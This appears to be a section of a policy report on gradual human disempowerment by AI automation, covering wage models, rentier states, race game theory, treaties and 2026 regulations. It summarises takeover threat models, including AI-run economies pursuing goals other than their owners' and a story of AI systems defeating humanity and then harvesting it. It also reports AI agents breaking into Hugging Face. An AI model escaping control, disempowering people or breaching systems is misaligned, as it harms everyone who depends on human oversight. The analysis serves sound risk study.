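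Life might be very comfortable for a long time before any catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over where civilisation goes. The loss counts as permanent only if people have no realistic way of regaining that influence. Depending on machines is not enough, since people already depend on electricity without being controlled by it.

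### An economy that sells to itself

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave an early version of the economic argument. In their scenario, idealistic people set up corporations that run themselves, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Similar corporations then take up mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the others. If these corporations can sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity loses its "trade leverage", because strikes and boycotts have no effect on companies that neither employ people nor sell to them.

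Critch and Krueger think trade between machines would threaten human survival only through its side effects. The machines might use up resources people need or release waste they can't tolerate. People would have nothing to offer the automated corporations in return for restraint, so the corporations would need some other reason to spare them. Nobody would have launched the machine economy as a whole, so nobody in particular would be responsible for making it safe.

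*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) turned this into a story about a "production web". Companies buy software that advises their managers and soon replaces them, and firms that don't buy it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other. They retire their human staff on generous terms and sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies are working towards goals other than human wellbeing, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

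Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, regulators demand better reports, but countries with looser rules get richer until the strict ones relax theirs. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person probably catches up. So shutting down a single company would achieve little.

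A commenter objects that the post assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may rebel. This is a good reason to expect a slower process, but not necessarily a different outcome.

The more important assumption is about the companies' real goals. They are meant to maximise production, but their real goals are encoded in large neural networks that nobody understands. Companies that did what their shareholders wanted would stop long before the oxygen ran out, because the shareholders need it to survive. The production web is therefore mostly about AI that does not follow its owners' wishes, which falls outside this report's definition of misuse. The loss of leverage is still relevant to misuse, because it would happen even if every machine obeyed its owner.

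### Wages before the last tasks

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of these systems can run without people. Household spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for work has been around 60 per cent for over a century, so people are both the main buyers and the main suppliers. If machines replace their work, people lose the income they use to buy things.

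Wages could fall too late to give an early warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow as AI takes over tasks and then collapse shortly before it can do all of them.

The reason is the bottleneck tasks discussed earlier. Suppose that production needs many tasks in fixed proportions, that a robot does as much as a worker at any task it can do, and that there are 19 robots for every worker. While workers are scarce, output depends on how much of the work that machines can't do they can complete. If machines can do a share *b* of the tasks, each worker produces and earns 1/(1 − *b*) times as much as in an economy without machines.

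| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 94% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 100% |
| 96% | 20 | 1 | 5% |

Up to 95 per cent automation, there are more robots than the automated tasks can use, so an extra robot earns its owner nothing. Beyond that point, there are too few human tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with robots for work. A worker then earns exactly as much as one robot does. Output still rises, but wages fall by more than nine-tenths. In reality, proportions are not completely fixed, so wages would fall less suddenly and machine owners would start earning something earlier.

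Wages fall when the automation of tasks overtakes the building of machines. With 99 robots per worker, wages would start to fall when 99 per cent of tasks were automated, instead of 95 per cent. They would never fall if some tasks always needed people and robots kept multiplying, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulation with a permanent human share. Rising wages are therefore no evidence that workers will still be needed in ten years. A government that waited for wages to fall before acting would start just as its citizens were losing their power to strike.

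### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists have a traditional reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. In 1817 David Ricardo explained why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to a person and a robot. Suppose a robot can cook 100 meals or write 100 reports in a day, and a person can cook 10 meals or write 2 reports. The robot gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report, so it makes sense for the person to cook and the robot to write.

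This principle, comparative advantage, guarantees that people could do something useful, but not that they could live on the pay. If a robot costs *c* a day to own and run, and a person does a fraction *h* of the robot's work at some task, no employer who can get more robots at that price will pay the person more than *ch* a day. If the robot costs $20 a day, the cook who makes a tenth as many meals can earn at most $2 a day.

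Trade between people and robots differs from trade between countries because a country can't manufacture more of its trading partner's workers. While robots are scarce, people can earn a good living by doing work that frees robots for other tasks. Once firms can build as many robots as they like, people can't earn more for a task than it would cost to have another robot do it.

Horses could still pull carts after tractors and lorries arrived, so they had not lost their comparative advantage. But feeding them cost more than their work was worth. The United States had over 20 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, though, people can own machines and vote.

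### Who owns the machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax whatever was left. He concludes that wealth would become extremely concentrated, but that humans would still own it.

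That is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would become poor, but it is little comfort to people who own nothing. The poorer half of American households own only about 1 per cent of household-held shares. If the economy grew 100-fold, $1,000 of shares that kept pace with it would become $100,000, but a family without shares would still have none. Even small shareholders might miss out if most of the growth came from private companies whose shares they could not buy.

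Owners who can no longer work also depend more on the law. An engineer who loses her savings can live on her salary, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if a government confiscates her shares or a court refuses to enforce her claim. People can also keep a legal title long after it stops giving them control. For example, the British king still appoints the prime minister but does not decide who gets the job.

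In Critch and Tsimerman's story about unintentional omnicide, people become fond of their robots, which argue eloquently that they are sentient. Some jurisdictions grant robots legal rights, and some prohibit owning intelligent robots, considering it a form of slavery. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators, and people soon become a minority of both consumers and voters.

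Each reform in the story has a sympathetic motive, but competition does not explain why governments would adopt it. Davidson sees no competitive reason to let AI own capital, because an owner can just as well tell the AI to make as much money as possible for him and never check on it. This seems right, since competition can push people to delegate decisions without requiring them to give away the profits.

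*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI systems, considers the objection that corporations run by AI and owned by people would speed up human disempowerment. It replies that the returns from automated labour have to go somewhere. It also argues that a human owner would be reluctant to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own goals. But an owner can only stop such spending after noticing it, and few shareholders today could say what their companies spend most of their money on.

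### Whether anyone would still grow food

Critch and Tsimerman's story ends in famine. Landowners in more and more regions find that solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earn more than crops. People protest, but they are poor and the robots outnumber them. Most of the survivors starve within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

Whether machines would need that much land depends on how far the economy grows. By Binder's figures, solar panels on 0.3 per cent of the Earth's land would meet today's demand for energy. After that demand had doubled five times, the panels would need about 10 per cent of the land, and after seven doublings about 38 per cent, roughly the area that farms and pastures cover now. Panels could go in deserts first, so farmland would come under serious pressure only near the end of the boom Binder describes.

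Food growers would then have to outbid the solar companies. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. At the same yield, panels on that plot would generate roughly 700,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If electricity sold for one cent per kilowatt-hour, an invented price, the plot's output would be worth $7,000 a year before the cost of the panels.

Keeping the land for food would therefore cost up to $7,000 per person a year, or $56 trillion for eight billion people. This is about half of what the world produces now, but only about 0.4 per cent of what an economy 128 times as large would produce. Such an economy could afford to feed everyone, so a famine would happen only because the people with money would not spend half a per cent of it on everyone else's food and no government made them.

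If ten million owners had all the money in a fully automated economy, they would pay for enough farmland to feed themselves, and perhaps to grow luxuries such as wine, but not to feed everyone else. Everyone else would need the owners' generosity, some property of their own, or a vote that still influenced policy.

People have starved before because they could not afford the food around them. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed at least two million people, happened mainly because rural labourers' wages fell far behind the price of rice. Other scholars dispute how much rice was available, but few would deny that the poorest died first. Sen also observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press. If that pattern holds, the danger of mass starvation depends more on whether democracy survives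 than on how far wages fall.

### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues expect democracy to weaken for much the same reason that they expect wages to fall. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have had to educate and listen to them. If AI produced most of the wealth, governments could live on taxes from AI companies. Paying everyone an income from these taxes would make up for the lost wages, but people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them.

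*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison with rentier states, which live on a resource such as oil instead of their people's work. It urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The proposal is in some tension with that concern, because a government that collected such a tax would have even less need to tax its people's work.

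The evidence from oil states is better than most evidence about future economies, but it has long been disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied heavily on oil exports were more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East and after he adjusted for income and other factors. He found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can tax less and spend more on patronage; they can afford larger security forces; and oil wealth doesn't move people into the jobs and education that tend to make them demand a say.

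Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with oil may differ from others in ways that researchers have not measured. A badly governed country might also depend on oil because nobody has built any other industry there. So they used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself before and after it became rich in resources. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to support authoritarian rule, and judged that only eight of 53 states that relied on resources might have been worse off politically.

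Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the money went to the state. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as producers. They did so five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil and gas per person a year are counted as producers.

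They also found a flaw in the analysis of the 53 states, which looked only at countries with oil and so had no control group. Most of these states had become more democratic over time, but so had nearly all other countries, and those without oil had moved further toward democracy.

The same Ross wrote the 2001 paper, so he was defending his own result. The later period also includes the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and of military governments in Latin America, where many countries had little oil. Controls for individual countries and years don't completely rule out events like these as an explanation. Still, the timing fits the theory unusually well, since oil did little to help autocrats until they got the money from it.

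AI companies might resemble oil companies before the 1970s, with most of the profits going to firms instead of governments. The rentier theory would then apply only weakly to the state, and the firms would have the freedom that oil money gave to rulers. If a government took over the companies or taxed them heavily, its position would be closer to Saudi Arabia's.

However, the studies by Ross and by Andersen and Ross mainly explain why autocracies stay autocratic. They provide much less evidence about whether a democracy would stop being one if it became rich from something other than its people's work. They also give little support to the prediction that a state will let people starve when it doesn't need their taxes. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have lost much more political influence than material comfort. Both states provide them with free health care and well-paid government jobs, although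 most workers there are foreigners with far fewer rights.

Their rulers have had a reason to share the money, because it buys loyalty from people who might otherwise rebel and from the soldiers who would have to stop them. Robot police would make the loyalty of both groups less important.

### Norway

Norway is the usual counterexample. It found a huge oil field in 1969, and the state takes most of the profit from its oil and gas. The government puts this money into a fund that invests abroad, and limits how much of the fund it spends each year. By 2025 the fund was worth around $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. Norway has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world.

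By 1969, when Norway struck oil, Norwegians had had parliamentary government for generations and universal suffrage for more than half a century. They also had honest officials and strong unions, so voters could decide what to do with the oil money before any ruler could use it to stop depending on them. Norway shows that a democracy can receive an enormous income that few of its people work for and remain a democracy. For AI, this suggests that a country has a much better chance of doing the same if it settles who owns the machines while ordinary people still have power.

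Norway doesn't show what happens when people are no longer needed. Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, and the country's sovereign wealth fund covers only about a quarter of the government's budget. The country also conscripts soldiers. A ruler who ignored the population would soon run out of nurses, engineers and tax revenue. Norway would be a real test only if it lived on the fund alone and machines did all the work.

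### Soldiers and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues also cite Charles Tilly, a sociologist who argued that the need for taxes and soldiers helped make European states more responsive to their people. Some reforms fit his argument well. In 1918, at the end of the First World War, Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men and many women. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after years of sending 18-year-olds to Vietnam.

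In other cases, military service and the right to vote didn't go together. Women in New Zealand got the vote in 1893 without serving in any army. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history but never held a free election while it needed that army. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but officials in much of the South kept them from voting until the 1960s.

Adam Przeworski, in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), studied how countries extended the vote and concluded that poorer people had mostly forced their way into politics through the threat of unrest. If so, their ability to cause trouble protected them, rather than their usefulness as soldiers. An automated state could remove that protection too. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to predict protests and stop them before they can put pressure on anyone.

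The end of mass armies provides a more encouraging test. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), examined the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways made it possible to move and supply enormous armies in the nineteenth century, and by the late twentieth, accurate long-range weapons had made such armies less useful. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and France and Germany later suspended conscription, but none of the three took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted.

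A right can therefore last at least half a century after the need that may have helped create it has gone. But these governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, so they lost only one of several reasons to listen to them. Full automation could remove nearly all of those reasons within a few years.

### How neglect makes abuse easier

A ruler who harms his people usually loses some of what they produce. Suppose a crackdown makes people produce a fifth less. If they produce everything in the economy, total output falls by 20 per cent. If they produce only 5 per cent of it, as in the last row of the wage table, total output falls by 1 per cent, and he could repress them for years and hardly notice the loss.

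If most people lived on payments from the state, a ruler would have a new way to punish opponents. Stopping a person's income attracts less attention than an arrest and can be done by software. In Venezuela, human rights groups have accused the government of using subsidised food to reward supporters and put pressure on opponents. People there can at least try to support themselves by working, but the threat would be much more serious if wages had collapsed.

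All of this could happen without a sudden seizure of power. An elected leader could inherit a state that had slowly stopped needing its citizens, without anyone planning it, and abuse that position by making the payments conditional on good behaviour.

In the cruellest version, Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI that intends to kill, AI systems win a war against the people who oppose them and then rule the survivors. The survivors are kept entertained and comfortable while the AI systems still need them. Meanwhile, the AI systems build a large robot fleet and an economy that can run without humans, and nobody notices because people no longer have the power to investigate. Once the economy is complete, the AI systems harvest the biosphere, including humans, for fuel and building materials.

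This is not misuse, because nobody ordered it, and the human owners can't help because they have already lost. But a human ruler could follow the same order of events. While he still depends on the population, observers can't tell whether he treats people well out of kindness or is waiting until he no longer needs them. Whether production can run without the population is therefore a better warning sign than how well the government treats people now.

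Being needed has not always protected people. Slave owners needed their slaves, and King Leopold's agents in the Congo needed people to collect rubber. Both did terrible things to make people work. Full automation would have the benefit of removing this motive for cruelty.

But states have also killed people because they considered them useless. Nazi Germany murdered more than 200,000 people with disabilities or mental illnesses, after propaganda had presented them as an expensive burden. Public protests, including sermons by a Catholic bishop, helped persuade Hitler to halt the central gassing programme in 1941, though the killing continued less openly. The regime still needed the support of the victims' relatives and neighbours for the war. If it had needed nobody's support, it probably would not have stopped the gassing.

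### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that gradual scenarios of this kind leave out most of what societies do. People notice changes, argue about them, form movements and change the law. Just as a bank can fail because customers believe it will, the expectation of powerful AI could cause conflict before the AI arrives. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse, and thinks this makes the future they describe less likely.

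The criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies which profit from automation will use their money to influence politics and culture, and that using one institution to correct another can weaken the one doing the correcting. But they don't show that resistance would usually lose. The tobacco industry, one of their examples, delayed regulation for decades and then lost much of the argument in many countries. Jedlička's alternative is not obviously safer, since violent resistance to automation could give a government an excuse to automate its police.

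Davidson argues that if people lose power gradually, they will have time to understand the problem and respond to it with help from AI, so he suggests leaving work on it until later. He also finds it hard to believe that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let competition take away their power when truthful AI could warn them. In notes he describes as very rough, he guesses that everyone being disempowered while AI does what people want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

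His reply protects the few dozen better than it protects anyone else. He also underestimates how pleasant the early stages could be. In the wage example, workers are paid the most just before they lose everything, and most people don't demand a different system while they are well paid. Much of the change could also happen within ordinary jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could win on cost while their work, though still signed by a person, reflected human values less and less.

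Davidson also tries to make the best case for the other side and finds it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and new ideologies justify giving AI more resources. People who insist on truthful AI are slower to deploy it, so their share of the economy shrinks each year. Nobody has to seize power, but AI has to stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of AI systems are supposedly working to fix that. He doubts this halfway state would be stable.

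Some of the disagreement is about values. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct the economy, even if they lived as well as they do now. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to wiser, well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He compares human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions, though a child's parents normally want him to grow up. People who live on payments from owners or rulers would need some assurance that the payments will continue when those in charge change their minds or their heirs take over. They could demand this most effectively while some tasks still depend on them, by insisting on shares in the machines or constitutional guarantees before they agree to train their replacements.

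## Whether competition forces full automation and whether law can restrain it

A country whose workers won such guarantees might fall behind a neighbour without them. Most scenarios in this field rely on that fear. A firm that keeps its staff has higher costs than a rival that replaces them, and an army that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't. Each firm or army might prefer that people stay in charge, but none can bring that about alone. On this view, legislators will act only after the machines are running and their owners can afford to lobby against limits.

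Binder applies the argument to whole countries. He writes that if one American state bans the robots, companies will build their factories in a neighbouring state, which will get the profits. If the United States gives up the technology and China doesn't, China will soon have far more industry. Even if both gave it up, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country, and the temptation to use them would never fade.

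This argument is more convincing about power than about prosperity. A country without robot factories could still buy cheap goods from a neighbour that had them, although its own manufacturers might need tariffs to survive. But it could not safely rely on that neighbour for its defence. Binder's claim that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere is also doubtful for the early years, because so few suppliers make advanced chips. A handful of governments could delay construction until other countries learned to make their own chips.

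### The race as a game

The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep it than if they both break it. In the table, country A chooses a row and country B chooses a column. The numbers are invented and give the value of each outcome, first for A and then for B.

| | B keeps people in charge | B automates fully |
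|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A automates fully** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both automate and get 1 each.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formula in which a country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove, because it leaves out the harm from accidents, so a country that slows down for safety can only lose.

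There is no dilemma if automation is good for everybody. If the 1s were 4s, both countries would automate and be better off for it. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is like this, because two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. But unsafe play also adds to the risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. If both are always unsafe, each can expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Racing is therefore worse for both only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent.

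Firms can face a dilemma even without any danger of war. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. Suppose there are two firms, a worker costs 100, a machine that does the same job costs 60, and each worker who loses a job spends 60 less on the industry's products. A firm that automates alone saves 40 and loses 30 in sales, while its rival loses the other 30. If both automate, each saves 40 but loses 60. With ten firms, a firm that automates alone loses only 6 in sales, so more competition strengthens the incentive to automate.

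In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and the effect shrinks if they buy some. The effect would also be weaker among steelworks and robot factories that mostly sell to each other, because they would lose few customers by laying people off.

### Detection, waiting and danger to oneself

Even imperfect inspections could make an agreement between the two countries worth keeping. Suppose inspectors catch a breach early with probability *d*, and if they do, the other country automates too and both get 1. A country that cheats can expect 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*. If *d* is above one half, this is less than the 3 it gets by complying.

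But a country that expects the other to cheat will still cheat. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios about AI risk, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Governments can resolve a stag hunt by talking if they come to trust each other, but talking doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma unless it changes the payoffs.

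Inspectors also have to detect breaches quickly. If a country four times as large as its rival does not grow while the rival doubles every year, it loses its lead after two years. If it discovers the breach within six months, the rival has grown by only about 40 per cent and the leader can still respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on checks built into AI chips, argues that verification would probably make agreements more stable because a party that cheated would find it harder to build a large lead.

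Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The game has four possible outcomes, depending mainly on how far ahead the leader is and how bad the catastrophe would be:

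- both pause
- both race
- each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same
- the leader pauses and the follower races

Two states are most likely to race when they are almost level. A large lead lets the leader wait, but the follower may see that caution as a chance to catch up. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

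They mainly argue that a state may pause out of self-interest if it fears the catastrophe enough. The same can happen in the table above. If automating brings a risk *p* of a disaster at home that lowers the country's payoff by 10, automating alone is worth 5 − 10*p*, and automating when the other country does too is worth 1 − 10*p*. Above a risk of 20 per cent, each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Between 10 and 20 per cent, each would like to be the only one that automates.

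But self-interest is a good restraint only where the people who decide are also in danger. They are in the catastrophe Roussel and colleagues describe, where an AI escapes everyone's control and threatens its makers too. With misuse, the machines obey their owner and the danger falls mostly on other people. A president who plans a coup does not see it as a reason against automating the army, and owners may lose very little if nobody looks after the unemployed.

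*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race, an effect missing from the table. If B copied A, A would get 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it would hold back.

AI companies have sometimes held back without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Axios reported in August 2026, and in September it stopped training its most capable models after another incident. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition never lets anyone stop. But the companies were responding to danger from their own systems, where the game predicts restraint, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would give up a profitable factory to protect strangers.

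### Two treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restrained a profitable technology. Refrigerators and aerosol cans used chemicals called CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined the treaty, and production of the substances it covers has fallen by about 99 per cent. Members stopped trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a manufacturer that moved to one of those countries would have lost most of its customers. Richer members helped poorer ones pay for the switch. When production of a banned CFC resumed after 2012, scientists detected the rise in emissions and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

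The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows that a state can cheat on a treaty that has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Yet the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, was not defeated for lack of them. Because it had nuclear weapons, it could do without biological ones even while the Soviet Union cheated.

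A ban on self-sufficient production would be easier to check than the ban on biological weapons, because a chain of mines, power stations and factories is hard to hide, but much harder to sustain than the ban on CFCs. Chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs that did nearly the same job at a modest cost, whereas a country without automated factories would give up an enormous amount of output. A treaty might also come too late. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after scientists published the first warning about CFCs, and an economy that doubled every year would reach the Earth's physical limits sooner. Bans on particular uses of automation, such as automatic retaliation, seem more realistic than a ban on automation.

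### Requiring human approval

Rules that require human approval could block both a runaway drone war and a coup by obedient robots. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on such a rule in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

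Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

Much depends on what counts as "major". In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, the drones' rules are narrow at first, and the war grows out of border violations that nobody would call major operations. A general could also approve a whole campaign once and leave the rest to the machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Even a conscientious official can't review requests carefully if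 there are too many, since clearing 2,000 in an eight-hour shift leaves about 14 seconds for each.

California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone has a similar weakness, because a manager could approve every dismissal the software suggests. The ban also governs only who makes the decision, so a company could still replace its entire workforce with machines if a person gave the order.

### Limiting what AI can own

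Laws that bar AI systems from owning property or becoming legal persons would prevent the scenario in which robots earn wages, become a majority of voters and outbid people for farmland. Idaho and Utah already rule out legal personhood for AI. If Davidson is right that competition gives nobody a reason to let AI own capital, a country would lose little by passing such a law.

A person could get around the law by lending his name to a company that an AI system runs, or by registering the company in a country with looser rules. Courts would then have to find out who really decides how the money is spent, as they already try to do with shell companies. These laws also do nothing about human owners who neglect everyone else. They could be unjust if some AI systems turned out to be sentient, although a government could forbid cruelty to machines without letting them own property or vote. Critch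 and Tsimerman expect most solutions to involve balancing security and liberty, for AI systems as well as for people.

### Taxes and public shares

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared six remedies for excessive automation and found that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects it. The tax should equal the sales that other firms lose when a firm automates the task, which is 30 in the two-firm example. A firm that automated alone would then lose 20 instead of gaining 10, so neither would automate. A tax on profits doesn't change the choice, because a firm that keeps only part of its profit still wants to maximize it. Nor does a basic income paid to everybody, because it raises sales whether or not firms automate.

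Voluntary agreements also fail in the model, because each firm gains by breaking the agreement and its rivals can't see how much it has automated. A tax office can demand records, but firms could avoid a tax on automation by automating abroad and importing the products, unless the government taxed those too. A new factory that has never employed anyone hasn't replaced any workers, so to tax it officials would have to guess how many tasks people might have done there.

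The tax corrects for lost customers and would prevent a coup or a war only by accident. A basic income or a public share in the machines fails in the model, but may be more useful to people whose work is no longer needed, because it gives them something to live on even if automation continues. If the world economy were 128 times as large as it is today, a public share of 1 per cent of output would be more than the whole world now produces.

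A government could take a small stake like this without waiting for its rivals, because the stake would hardly slow the country's growth. It would probably have to be compulsory, because in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm that gives its workers a dollar of profit gets back only a fraction of it in sales, so no firm offers to share. Owners could weaken the public's claim by never paying dividends or by issuing themselves new shares. A ruler could also seize the fund, so it would need legal protection that one leader could not easily remove.

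### Auditing the companies

Audits could expose a hidden loyalty or a shared flaw, but they would not stop a leader who openly demands obedience. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to have four layers of oversight:

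- controls that monitor its models, including for biological, chemical and hacking risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one, or have one version of a model examined and then release another. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the accord allows for the measures to become law later.

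Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines, which are not legally binding. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will aim to hold their first reviews by the same date.

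Illinois has its own audit law, and the European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, test them, have them withdrawn from the market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company can avoid these rules by staying out of the European market, which would be expensive for one that sells chatbots but much less so for one that uses its best models only to run its own factories.

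### Controlling chips and electricity

Limits on chips or electricity could stop a company from building a robot economy before anyone can control it, and could help countries check on each other. On 16 November the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, which closes one way around the earlier limits. China can also make its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it may still buy while it tries to produce its own, and he thought it was probably many years behind.

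He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead, so these controls are as much a way of competing as of restraining competition. They might let the United States wait longer, but they also give China a reason to become self-sufficient.

Electricity use would be a better sign of automated heavy industry than chips, because a steelworks needs far more power than its robots' chips do. A government could require a licence for any site above a certain size. An owner might try to avoid this by dividing the plant into smaller ones or generating power on the site, though satellites can detect large solar farms. Licensing would not restrain a government that wanted the factories for a war or to stop depending on its citizens. It would also let officials favour their allies. Critch and Tsimerman point out that any means of preventing omnicide requires somebody to have the power to prevent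 it.

### Rules for models and rules for factories

Nearly all the measures of 2026, including the US–China dialogue, are about AI models. The two governments agreed in September to begin talks by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

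| Measure | Force | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | AI models |
| US–China dialogue | Talks | AI models and military decisions |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding | AI models |
| Illinois's audit law | Binding | AI models |
| California's ban on firing by AI alone | Binding | Dismissals in any workplace, but not automation itself |
| US chip controls | Binding | Hardware that models and automated factories both need |
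| The companies' own pauses | Voluntary | AI models |

Machinery rules do apply in factories, but Perlo and colleagues find that the existing ones are poorly suited to highly autonomous robots, and that the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules overlap in confusing ways. Such rules mainly address whether a robot might injure someone, so a factory could pass every safety test and still be part of an industry that no longer needs anybody's consent.

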